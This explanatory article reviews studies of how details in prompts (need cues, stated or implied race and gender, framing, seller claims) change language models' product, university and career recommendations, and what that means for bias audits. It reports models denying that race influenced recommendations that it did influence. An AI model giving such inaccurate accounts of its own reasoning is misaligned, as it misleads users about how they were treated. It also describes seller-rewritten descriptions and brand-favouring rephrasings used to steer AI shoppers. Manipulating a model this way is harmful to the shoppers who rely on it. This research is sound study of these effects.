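# How attribute cues in prompts steer AI recommendations and confound bias audits

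## What is an attribute cue, and what does a bias audit compare?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, recommend products, universities and neighbourhoods, and some companies use them to screen job applicants. A model bases its recommendation on the whole prompt (the text it receives), so a detail that the user mentions in passing can change the answer. An attribute cue is text that signals a property of the user, the need or the product and may change the recommendation. A bias audit changes one feature of a prompt and compares the model's answers. Researchers use these audits to look for discrimination, stereotypes and hidden favouritism towards a brand, but the answers also differ when a model appropriately fits its recommendation to the user's needs.

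### One request in four versions

Suppose a user wants headphones and an assistant has two pairs to choose from. The product page for one pair includes the line "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". An auditor could run four versions of the request.

| Version | What the model reads | Kind of cue |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "I need wireless headphones." | None |
| Need | The same, plus "I just earned a small reward, so this is a treat." | Need cue |
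| Identity | The same as the plain version, plus "I am 70 years old." | Identity cue |
| Reworded fact | The plain request, but the product page now reads "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" | Framing |

A need cue concerns what the user wants or the situation they are buying in, and it doesn't change what the headphones can do. The treat sentence follows a template from *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), which takes five pairs of need cues from consumer research and compares them with a neutral "I need a" plus the product's name. In each pair, one cue suggests buying for pleasure and the other suggests an errand. Three pairs contrast a treat with an ordinary purchase, an upgrade with a routine replacement, and a gift card with a checking account. The other two vary the kind of shop page and whether the buyer is thinking about enjoyment or about trade-offs.

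An identity cue indicates who the user is, and the user may give it unintentionally. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) compared requests where users stated their race, mentioned something associated with a racial group, or wrote in a dialect associated with one. A name can also suggest a user's race. Someone who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" is asking the model to take their race into account, but someone who merely writes in a dialect is not.

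Framing means stating the same fact in a different form. The wording about returns comes from *A Cue's Hidden Price*, in which Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave AI shoppers pairs of products, either headphones or coffee machines, with matching prices, ratings and specifications. They also tested seller cues, which are claims that a seller places in a product's description, such as "Only a few left in stock" or "Recommended by audio experts". Unlike framing, a seller cue adds a new claim, although in a real shop the seller usually writes both.

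These cues reach the model by different routes. Need and identity cues normally arrive in the user's message, but they can also come from stored memory, the notes that some chatbots keep from earlier conversations. The model might then receive an age the user mentioned in March along with a request for headphones in June. Seller cues and framing arrive with the product page. The operator, the company that builds a service on top of the model, adds instructions that the user may never see. The test prompt that Buecheler and colleagues print has most of these parts, in this order: an instruction to act as a shopping assistant, a customer's request, two product cards with the cue as the last sentence of one description, and a question that allows only "Left" or "Right" as an answer.

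Model developers rank some of these sources. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a guide to the company's rules for model behaviour, describes different levels of authority for instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. In the rules themselves, OpenAI (2025) tells models to obey developers and users except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. A product description is meant as information, not instruction, but it can still change the model's choice.

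### How a cue moves a choice

Responsiveness is any change in a recommendation that a cue causes, before anyone judges it good or bad. Measuring it takes a model of choice, and the usual one is simple. Each option has a score, which adds up the weights of its attributes, its brand name, its position in the list and any cue attached to it:

score = rating + price + brand name + list position + cue

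The logit formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(option) = exp(score of that option) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the options

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The formula is based on the assumption that every score also has a random part, which varies from trial to trial, and that the option with the highest total is chosen. In an audit, the probability corresponds to the choice rate, the share of trials in which the model recommends the option. The economist Daniel McFadden described several independent origins of the formula, including work on bioassay and travel demand, in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976).

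The example below uses invented weights and shows pair B twice, first without a seller cue and then with one that calls it a best-seller.

| Term | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, 2 per star | 4.4 stars: 8.8 | 4.5 stars: 9.0 |
| Price, −0.05 per dollar | 130 dollars: −6.5 | 120 dollars: −6.0 |
| Brand name | 0.6 | 0 |
| List position | First: 0.3 | Second: 0 |
| **Score without the cue** | **3.2** | **3.0** |
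| Seller cue | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Score with the cue** | **3.2** | **4.0** |

Without the cue, exp(3.2) is 24.5 and exp(3.0) is 20.1, so the model recommends B in 20.1 ÷ 44.6 of trials, or 45%. With the cue, exp(4.0) is 54.6 and B's share rises to 69%, the same increase that a 20-dollar price cut would produce.

Odds are the probability of one outcome divided by the probability of the other, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The odds of B against A start at 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or 0.82, so the log-odds are −0.2, which equals B's score minus A's. The cue raises the log-odds to 0.8, and this increase of 1.0 is the cue's weight. An increase of 1.0 always multiplies the odds by 2.718, but its effect in percentage points depends on the starting point. It moves an option from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) measured bias in log-odds in *Evaluating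 and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* because effects look small in percentages near 0% or 100%.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) estimated such weights for AI shoppers in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. They showed the models eight products in a grid of two rows and, across 500 scenarios per product category, shuffled positions, prices, ratings, review counts and tags such as "Sponsored". Consumer researchers call this kind of design a conjoint experiment. The top row had a weight of 1.22 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These weights mean that the odds of choosing a product in the top row over an identical one directly below it were 3.4 to 1 for Claude and 1.4 to 1 for Gemini.

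The additive score is a simplification, and the evidence for it is mixed. Buecheler and colleagues switched three seller cues on and off in all eight combinations and found no sign that one cue strengthened or weakened another in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, but with only six product pairs they could not rule out moderate interactions. However, a cue can change how much the other attributes count. Each extra percentage point of price cut GPT-4o's log-odds of choosing the more expensive product by about 1.1 when no cue was present, but by only about 0.3 when that product carried a strong best-seller claim. The theory of human choice that Sun and colleagues tested predicts a similar effect for need cues, because a buyer who thinks of a purchase as a treat gives quality more weight relative to price.

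The formula has a second weakness, which McFadden calls "independence from irrelevant alternatives": the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the list. If a near-copy of pair B is added to the example without the cue, the formula lowers A's share from 55% to 38%. In reality, we would expect the two copies to split B's old share and leave A's about the same. This problem does not arise in an audit with only two products.

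### The paired audit

The method for testing cues comes from research on hiring. Researchers in Britain had been sending employers written applications under different names since about 1970. The best-known American version is by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*. They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, typically sending each employer two stronger and two weaker ones. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively African American name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh. Across the sample, the same résumé went to some employers with a White name and to others with an African American name. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with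 African American names. They estimated that a White name increased callbacks about as much as eight more years of experience.

Researchers can make a closer comparison with language models than with employers. An employer might notice two copies of one résumé, but a model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of the first, so researchers can submit the same résumé twice and change only the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 models and 24,024 pairs of applications per model, asking for a yes or no to a phone interview. Only pairs with split decisions contribute to the gap in acceptance rates. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, out of 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly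 favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names.

An audit can also measure the model's probabilities directly. Tamkin and colleagues wrote templates for 70 decisions, from loans to visas, and filled them with nine ages, three genders and five racial categories, producing 9,450 prompts. They recorded the probability that Claude 2.0, a 2023 Anthropic model, assigned to "yes". In a second set of prompts, a name replaced the stated race and gender. The probability of "yes" was higher for women and non-white applicants in both sets, but the difference was smaller when the prompts used names.

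If a researcher changes only the attribute cue in a prompt, and the two answers differ by more than repeated runs of one prompt would, then the changed text caused the difference for that model and that set of prompts. A survey of past decisions could not establish this.

The comparison leaves open what the text meant to the reader. A name that suggests race may also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan concede that, strictly, they measured the effect of how a name sounds. They used birth records to test whether class explained their results. Within each racial group, names from less educated families did not fare worse, which counts against that explanation. The same doubt applies to language models. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for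 the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways. The size of the measured bias, and even its direction, depended on the cue. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) lists published name audits that also disagree on direction, with some finding favouritism towards minority applicants and others finding penalties.

A difference between an assistant's answers to two prompts does not establish that anything went wrong. In hiring, the answer should usually stay the same when only the applicant's name changes, because the name has no bearing on the job. Shopping has no such benchmark, and an assistant that recommends the same headphones for long flights and for running in the rain has probably ignored the request.

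### Four explanations for one difference

If the treat sentence moves the recommendation from pair B to pair A, the more expensive pair from the better-known brand, there are four possible explanations.

The most innocent explanation for a changed recommendation is that the model responded usefully to the cue. The user hinted that they would pay for something nicer, and the model adjusted its recommendation. Models can do this well when the need is clear. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) tested models on pictures of shop shelves, and the commercially hosted ones picked the single product that met a stated need on 90% to 96% of shelves. An auditor who counted every change as bias would penalize models for this useful behavior.

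The second is stereotyping, where the model infers the user's wishes from a group the user seems to belong to. Kantharuban and colleagues found examples in university advice, using requests that expressed the same worry about cost and differed only in dialect. The answers to Black users put more emphasis on part-time work, and those to Hispanic users on lenient admissions. The word "treat" could work the same way if a model links it with buyers of a certain age or sex.

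A seller or an operator can also manipulate the recommendation. An operator might instruct the assistant to push pair A whenever a customer sounds ready to spend, and the treat sentence would then only trigger that instruction. Sellers can act through the product page. When Allouah and colleagues had a seller's AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI shoppers, a single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of their experiments. Influence alone does not prove manipulation, however, because a true best-seller claim gives the buyer information.

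The last explanation is the model's training. A standing preference is a tendency to favour a brand when the request gives no reason to. When given the same eight fitness watches and a request with no stated requirements, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. A planted preference is one that someone deliberately trained into the model without disclosing it.

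A fixed preference for one brand affects both versions of the prompt in a paired audit, so it cancels out in log-odds, but it still distorts the result in percentages. In the worked example, the best-seller claim lifted B from 45% to 69%. If brand A's weight were 3.6 instead of 0.6, the same claim would lift B from 4% to 10%. A preference also need not be fixed. If training has given brand A extra weight only when the user mentions a treat, the audit would show the same shift from B to A as it would for a model that considers what the user wants.

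## How much do details about the user change what is recommended?

One sentence about why someone is shopping can more than double how often a language model recommends the more expensive of two products. Sun and colleagues measured this in September 2026 using need cues like the sentence about a treat in the headphone example. They took the cues from research on human shoppers, which also predicts the effects the cues should have.

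### Buying for pleasure and buying for practical reasons

Since the early 1980s, consumer researchers have distinguished hedonic consumption, where the buyer wants an experience such as the taste of a good jam, from functional consumption, where the buyer has a task to finish, such as restocking the kitchen. Buyers care more about quality when a purchase is hedonic and more about price when it is functional. The same jar of jam can be either, depending on the circumstances. Helion and Gilovich (2014) found that gift cards encourage people to spend on pleasures, and Wakefield and Inman (2003) linked shoppers' price sensitivity to the occasion, who they are with and their income.

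Bordalo and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice*, explain such findings in two steps. The buyer first compares the situation with past purchases and classifies it as the kind it most resembles, so jam in an organic farm shop becomes a pleasure and jam in a convenience store becomes an errand. The classification then determines how much weight the buyer gives to each attribute:

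value = quality weight × quality − price weight × price

In an invented example, a standard jam costs 4 dollars and scores 50 for quality, while a fancy one costs 9 dollars and scores 70. If each dollar counts for 1 and each quality point for 0.2, the fancy jam's extra quality is worth 4 and its extra price counts 5 against it, so the buyer chooses the standard jam. If the farm shop raises the quality weight to 0.3, the extra quality is worth 6 and the buyer chooses the fancy one.

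Sun and colleagues tested whether language models behave this way. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five versions of each of 100 products, from budget to luxury, without brand names, and had GPT-5.4 score the quality of each description from 0 to 100. They then paired neighbouring versions, such as a graphite fishing reel for $29.99 and an aluminium one for $69.99, and asked each model which to buy. The request was either plain or included one of ten cues. The cues form five pairs, which draw on work by Bell and colleagues (2011), Koschmann and Isaac (2018), Thaler (1999), Okada (2005), and Liberman and Trope (1998), in the order of the table. The table shows the wording for a chef's knife.

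| What differs | Pleasure cue | Practical cue |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for buying now | Curious about knives and considering an upgrade | The old knife has worn down, and the user wants a replacement "without overpaying" |
| Shop page | A curated page with staff picks and notes on quality | A comparison page sorted by price |
| Payment | A birthday gift card | The user's checking account |
| Justification | A treat after a demanding project | An ordinary purchase with no special reason |
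| Focus | How the knife would feel to use | How to complete the purchase, and the trade-offs |

With both list orders, this gave 8,800 questions. Two further sets, which varied the premium product's price or quality, brought the total to about 140,000. Seven of the twelve models were smaller models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The other five were Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM 5.2, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

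Every model chose the premium product more often with pleasure cues than with practical ones, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. In the justification pair, which had the largest effect, the treat sentence raised the premium choice rate by 248% compared with its practical counterpart. The payment pair had the smallest effect, a 36% increase.

On average, the premium choice rate for the plain request was 2.8 times closer to the rate with pleasure cues than to the rate with practical cues. These models lean towards the premium product by default, and most of the difference between the two kinds of cue arises because practical cues make them choose it less often. An auditor who compared only pleasure cues with the plain request would find roughly a quarter of that difference.

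### Do the cues change how much price and quality count?

More premium choices would follow from the theory, but they would also follow if a pleasure cue simply added a fixed bonus to the premium product. To tell these apart, Sun and colleagues fitted a regression to the log-odds of choosing the premium product. Leaving out terms that control for the product pair, the type of cue and the list order, it looks like this:

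log-odds = a × pleasure + b × log(ratio) + c × pleasure × log(ratio)

"Pleasure" is 1 for a pleasure cue and 0 for a practical one. In the price experiment, the ratio is the factor, ranging from one to two, by which the researchers multiplied the premium product's price. In the quality experiment, it is the premium product's quality score divided by the standard product's. The coefficient a is the fixed bonus, b is the model's sensitivity to price or quality when the cue is practical, and c, the interaction term, is how much a pleasure cue changes that sensitivity.

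Suppose b is −2 in the price experiment. With a practical cue, doubling the premium product's price then lowers the log-odds by 2 × 0.69, or 1.39. If c is 0.5, the sensitivity with a pleasure cue is −1.5, and the same doubling lowers the log-odds by only 1.04. If c is zero, a pleasure cue can still increase premium choices through a, but price has the same effect on the log-odds as with a practical cue. The theory predicts that c is positive in both experiments, so a pleasure cue should make price matter less and quality matter more.

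Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue pair showed this pattern. In 12%, both weights moved in the opposite direction, and in the remaining 62%, one weight moved as predicted and the other did not. These figures cover 50 combinations from ten models and leave out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which do not expose the probabilities that the regression needs. If each weight had moved in a random direction, about 25% of the combinations would have matched the theory, so the result gives it little support. The shop-page pair produced the predicted pattern in six of the ten models, while the pair about the reason for buying now produced it in none.

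Doubling the premium product's relative price reduced the models' premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised them by 44 points. So the models weigh price against quality, and cues change their choices. The theory says that cues work in people by changing both weights, but in most cases they didn't work that way in the models. Sun and colleagues conclude that agreement between the choices of models and humans does not show that the same mechanism produced them. This matters to anyone who uses a language model as a stand-in for customers, because a model could correctly predict that a treat sentence sells more premium knives and still be wrong about how those customers would react to a price rise.

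The tests gave more support to the first step of the theory, classification. In one test, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models saw eight other shopping problems before a question that had no cue of its own. They then chose the premium product 49% of the time when all eight problems contained practical cues and 74% of the time when all eight contained pleasure cues. In another test, cues had the largest effect where a model was undecided without them. The researchers measured that effect in log-odds, so the starting percentage alone does not explain it. However, other theories could predict the same results, and nobody asked people these exact questions.

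Some of the cues also give a model a simpler reason to change its answer. A user who wants a replacement "without overpaying" has asked for a reasonable price, and a page sorted by price suggests the same preference. A model that recommends the cheaper knife may just be following the request. The payment cues don't suggest that preference, and they had the smallest effect. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the justification cues don't mention price either, and they had a larger effect.

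More capable models did not consistently respond less to the cues. The two larger Qwen 3 models responded less than the two smaller ones, but the largest Gemma 3 model responded about three times as much as the smallest. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash responded more than the largest Qwen 3 model. Letting the Qwen 3 models reason before answering didn't reduce the effect, and increased it in two of the four. Sun and colleagues suggest this may be because developers train models to work out what a user wants, and a model that does this well will respond more to hints.

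### Which brands change when the user changes

The knives and fishing reels had no brand names. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) tested how a description of the user affects which brands chatbots recommend, using chatbots that can look up information before they answer. All of them work for Unusual, a firm with a commercial interest in how AI recommends brands, and their paper advises companies to publish separate marketing content for each customer segment. Their finding that different users see different brands supports that advice.

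Each message began with one of ten personas (short descriptions of the user), such as a self-funded solo founder in the US, a procurement executive at a large American company, or a small-business owner in London. A request followed, such as "best CRM software" (software that keeps track of a company's customers). GPT-5.4-mini received eight requests at each of two levels of reasoning effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received four requests at one level. Each combination was run ten times, for a total of 2,000 runs.

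To compare the lists of brands, they used Jaccard overlap:

Jaccard overlap = brands on both lists ÷ brands on at least one of the lists

The overlap is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. If two lists of five brands share three, they contain seven different brands in total, so their overlap is 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. If they share two, it is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25.

A chatbot can name different brands each time it answers the same request, so a low overlap between two users' recommendations doesn't by itself show that details about the users made the difference. Jack and colleagues therefore split each persona's ten runs into two batches and used the overlap between the batches as a baseline. The effect of changing the user is the difference between this baseline and the overlap between different personas.

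| Model | Same persona, two batches | Different personas | Drop (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, low effort | 0.467 | 0.346 | 0.12 (0.09 to 0.15) |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 0.505 | 0.343 | 0.16 (0.14 to 0.19) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 0.424 | 0.222 | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.26) |

The drop of 0.12 to 0.20 is real but moderate. If every list had five brands, two different users would share about 0.6 to 1.2 fewer brands than one user who asks twice. The comparison is slightly uneven because the same-persona figure pools brands from five runs on each side, while the different-persona figure pools ten. The larger drop for Claude is based on only four requests, and its interval overlaps with that of GPT-5.4-mini at high effort.

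The changes were concentrated among mid-sized brands. Jack and colleagues sorted brands into five tiers by prominence and calculated a swap rate (1 minus the overlap between personas) for each tier. For market leaders, such as Salesforce and HubSpot in CRM software, the rate was 20% to 29%. For mid-market brands, it was 67% and 75% in the two GPT-5.4-mini set-ups and 39% for Claude. The researchers' explanation is that a model recommends the same one or two leaders to almost everyone and rarely mentions the smallest specialists, so the user's circumstances mostly determine which mid-market brands fill the remaining places. Researchers found the same pattern in older recommender systems, the software behind suggestions in online shops.

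The swap rates overstate the persona's effect, though, because they include variation between reruns. Across all tiers, two batches of answers for the same persona differed by about half, so some of the mid-market brands would have changed even if the same person had asked again.

The personas also mix cues about who the user is with cues about what the user needs. "Self-funded" suggests a small budget, and a finance manager in Germany may need software that fits German accounting, which would explain why DATEV and lexoffice appeared for that persona. Many users would want such changes. The results can't show how much of the drop comes from such useful information and how much comes from stereotypes about what founders or executives buy.

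### Stated and implied race

A user's race is much less relevant to which university or neighbourhood would suit them, unless they want it considered. Kantharuban and colleagues tested its influence in February 2025 by sending about 120,000 requests to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each simulated user asked for five universities, or for five neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. For each recommended place, the researchers looked up the share of students or residents who belonged to the user's racial group, then averaged these shares.

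The table gives the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four of the models recommended to Black users.

| Model | No racial cue | Dialect | Associated reference | Stated race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 12.5 | 19.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.4 | 9.4 | 16.6 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2 | 8.9 | 19.6 | 50.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3 | 11.7 | 30.8 | 44.6 |

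Stating one's race changed which places the models recommended the most. Mentioning a job, hobby or local amenity associated with a racial group had a smaller but consistent effect. Dialect alone barely changed which places the models recommended, but it did change how the models described those places. This ranking may not hold for other cues, since *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that the choice of cue can change an audit's conclusion.

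The way the associated references were chosen also made an effect easier to find. The researchers asked each model to list the items most stereotypical of each group, then removed items that overlapped between groups, so the test used associations that the models were known to have. A chance remark by a real user would probably have less influence.

Users who stated their race were also offered a narrower choice of neighbourhoods. Those that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained 7.8% of the three cities' Black population, while those recommended by Gemini 1.5 Pro contained more than half. A user who mentioned their race to get more relevant suggestions could be given the same few districts as everyone else who did so.

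White users got similar recommendations whether or not they revealed their race. The neighbourhoods GPT-4o recommended averaged 39.2% White residents in both cases. The plain request therefore already produced roughly what a White user would get, just as the plain request for a knife already favoured the premium product. Removing every identity cue from a prompt does not make the recommendation suit all groups equally.

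After each recommendation, the researchers asked the model, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When users had only implied their race, the models answered yes at most 7.7% of the time. A "no" was often wrong. When Gemini 1.5 Pro gave Black users that answer, the neighbourhoods it had recommended averaged 17.8% Black residents, compared with 11.3% for requests without a racial cue. For GPT-4o, the figures were 15.9% and 12.5%. Every model showed such a gap for non-White users. Asking the chatbot is therefore not a reliable way for users to learn whether their race influenced its recommendations. Kantharuban and colleagues call this obfuscation, but the false answers do not establish an intention to hide anything. A model generates new text when asked about an earlier choice, and that text need not reflect how it made the choice.

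### Gendered grammar and social class in study advice

English speakers can ask for advice without revealing their gender, but this is difficult in Italian. An undecided male student is *uno studente indeciso*, and an undecided female student is *una studentessa indecisa*. In *Beyond Names* (EACL 2026), Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues changed only these forms when asking eleven models to recommend five degree courses. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended computer engineering and economics to both students. It also recommended medicine, communication science and biotechnology to the male student, and nursing, linguistic mediation and psychology to the female student.

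They scored each list by how strongly it favoured science and technology. A course in those fields counted for 5 points in first place, 4 in second, and so on down to 1, so the maximum was 15. They compared groups by earth mover's distance, which here is the average number of points scores would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. The distance was 1.20 points between masculine and feminine requests and 0.33 between masculine and gender-neutral ones. Adding typical first names raised the distance between men and women to 1.73. Across this and two other measures, the word endings alone produced 61% to 76% of the difference that appeared with names.

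The results behind that average differed greatly depending on how the prompt was worded. The distance between the masculine and feminine versions was only 0.50 points when the prompt was in the first person ("I am a student") and 0.57 when a parent asked about a son or daughter, but it was 2.62 when the prompt said "You are a student". That last wording asks the model to play the student, so the answer may be more a prediction of what a young woman would choose than advice on what she should choose. Students seeking advice would normally write in the first person, where the effect was small.

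The eleven models ranged from GPT-3.5 to newer ones such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer models were not consistently less biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed less bias than the two Gemini 1.5 models, but Claude 4 Sonnet was no less biased than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-3.5 was among the least biased on one of the measures.

Class had a larger effect in Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*. Their simulated students asked for three master's programmes where they had a good chance of acceptance, and stated their gender, nationality and financial background, which was high, moderate or low class. The models did not have to infer it. The researchers scored the prestige of each university from 0 to 1 by its place in the QS world ranking:

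prestige = (1200 − rank) ÷ 1199

Mistral 7B's university recommendations for students with a high-class background had an average score of 0.96, which corresponds to a rank of about 44. Universities outside the top 1,200 scored zero. For students with a low-class background, the average score was 41% lower, at 0.57, or a rank of about 513. The drop was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.90 to 0.79, and for Gemma 7B, from 0.65 to 0.55.

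Some difference in the recommendations might be useful because money affects where someone can study, but the students asked where they could get in. A lower-ranked university also isn't necessarily cheaper, especially for someone who might win a scholarship. Shailya and colleagues call the pattern "digital gatekeeping". They tested only small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and they caution that larger or commercial models may behave differently.

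In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) found that identity cues also had uneven effects on models of that size. They gave Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B the job or news histories of 300 people per dataset and asked for five new titles. Some prompts referred to "this user", while others used a pronoun or a role such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen". They measured the Jaccard overlap between each group's list and the neutral "this user" list, then took the difference between the highest and lowest group. In job recommendations, this gap was 0.06 to 0.11 for pronouns but 0.35 to 0.57 for roles. Roles give more information about what work someone might want, so the larger gap is not necessarily a larger bias.

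Rotar and colleagues also told the models to reflect on possible biases and make the recommendations fair. For job recommendations, this reduced Llama's gap between roles from 0.50 to 0.14. But it raised Gemma's gap between pronouns from 0.06 to 0.17.

### What newer models infer, and whether they act on it

A model can infer details about the user without changing its answer. *What gives you away*, a forum post, tested for such inferences with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate, for example, the user's gender or class. The test changed one feature at a time in 48 ordinary messages, producing 520 pairs. In Llama 3.2 3B, adding a single emoji changed the probe's estimate of gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Words such as "cheapest" or "five-star" changed the estimate of social class in 27%. Three other small models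 gave similar results. A change in the probe's estimate does not show that the answer will change, and the post includes only one detailed example of a changed answer.

The same author then ran a small behavioural test on newer models, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. One simulated user mentioned Aspen and boarding school over several messages, and another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both asked the same question about salary, and the author asked the model to guess their incomes only afterwards. Gemini put the first user at roughly $800,000 to $1 million a year and the second at about $85,000. Yet it advised them to aim for about $147,500 and $145,000, a difference of less than 2%. Claude showed the same general pattern. GPT declined to guess an income but identified Aspen and boarding school as clues.

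Names had little effect in the same series of tests. Emily and Michael got the same advice, although the statement "I am a woman" did change it. But adding an emoji and a chatty tone to a request for a book recommendation shifted the suggestions towards romance, while a blunt version of the request produced more science fiction and thrillers. The author guesses that the models have been trained to avoid varying their answers where a difference would look like discrimination, as with pay or medical advice, but not where it would look like a matter of taste.

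Some medical evidence fits this idea. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports none of the racial or sex disparities documented in human pain assessment, whether the prompt stated the patient's identity or implied it with a name. In four open models, the one apparent pattern seemed to come from a single name. But the models had to give short answers in a fixed format, and longer advice might differ. The researchers also wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first results.

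The salary evidence is harder to reconcile with it. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 86,000 queries about job negotiations and found differences in the kind of advice where the small test had found almost none. In their first experiment, 6,000 queries in which the user stated their gender, men received salary targets averaging $2,408 more than women's. In the second, only first names and matching pronouns signalled gender, and the qualifications and jobs were the same. All four models recommended higher targets for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell in between.

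The models' priorities also differed between women and men. Born and colleagues asked the models to rank 25 things a candidate could negotiate. The odds of a higher ranking for remote work were 2.3 times as high for women as for men, and the ratio for parental leave was about the same. The models ranked stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. None of the prompts mentioned children or what the candidate wanted. When 500 American adults rated the same 25 terms, the ones they associated with caregivers tended to be those the models favoured for women, and the ones they associated with breadwinners tended to be those favoured for men.

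The two salary results conflict less than they seem to. The income test varied class and the larger study varied gender, and a model may treat the two differently. A person's family wealth also has little bearing on what a given job pays, so a model that bases its advice mainly on the job would probably give both users similar advice. More importantly, the $2,500 difference in the small test looked negligible, but it is about the same size as the $2,408 gap that Born and colleagues measured with thousands of queries. A handful of conversations cannot distinguish a gap of that size from chance. The larger study also did not include GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5, so it is unclear whether these newer models have a smaller gender gap in salary advice or whether the small test could not detect one.

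## How much do wording, sellers' claims and list order change it?

The text a model reads about products can also change its recommendation, even when the user and the products stay the same. A seller can reword a fact or add a claim, and the shop decides which product to list first.

### The same fact in different words

Levin and Gaeth (1988), in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, asked people to rate ground beef with one of two equivalent labels, "75% lean" or "25% fat". People rated the beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean", but the difference shrank once they had tasted it.

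Levin and Gaeth explain this with an averaging model, in which a judgement is the weighted average of everything the person knows about the product:

judgement = (label weight × label value + taste weight × taste value) ÷ (label weight + taste weight)

In an invented example, a shopper gives "lean" 8 points, "fat" 4 and the taste 6. Before tasting, the two labels lead to judgements 4 points apart. If taste then counts as much as the label, the judgements are 7 and 5. If it counts three times as much, they are 6.5 and 5.5. Tasting the product reduces the label's effect but doesn't remove it.

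The effect also depends on whether the buyer cares about the attribute. Braun, Gaeth and Levin (1997), in *Framing Effects with Differential Impact*, gave people chocolate in realistic packaging labeled either "20% fat" or "80% fat-free". The wording affected only women, for whom fat content was especially important.

A language model cannot taste anything, so only other text, such as reviews or test results, can weaken a label's effect. Recent tests outside shopping show that models are sensitive to framing. *FramingQA* (2026) reports that nine models gave inconsistent answers about the same facts when the framing of the question changed, even where their average accuracy was high. But its questions can contain false presuppositions, which could mislead a model more than a choice between "lean" and "fat". *DeFrame* (2026) compares positive and negative wordings in tests for social bias and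 finds that the gap between their results is generally smaller in larger models, though not in every setting.

Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Whisperer*, measured how much users' wording of a request affects which brands a model mentions. They wrote three to ten paraphrases of a request for each of 77 product categories and collected 1,000 answers to each from four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The gap between the paraphrases that produced the most and the fewest mentions of a brand averaged between 7.4 and 18.6 percentage points, depending on the model. In the most extreme case, a brand of pressure cooker went from never appearing to always appearing.

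These figures compare the extremes of each set, so two paraphrases picked at random would differ by less. Some paraphrases also changed the request. One pressure-cooker version asked for durable construction, while the other mentioned a digital display, so the difference came partly from a need cue.

In a second test, Lin and colleagues replaced a few words in the prompts with synonyms chosen to favour a particular brand. For brands that appeared in at most half of the original answers, mentions rose by about 1 point on average, but the largest increase was 78 points. A small rewording therefore usually has little effect, but someone who tries many can find one that has a large effect. This matters when a company suggests prompts for its users to send. In a study with 845 people, participants rated the altered prompts and answers as equivalent to the originals in 42 of 48 comparisons. The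 models tested are now old, so the figures are evidence that the effect can occur, but not of its current size.

### Sales claims in a simulated shop

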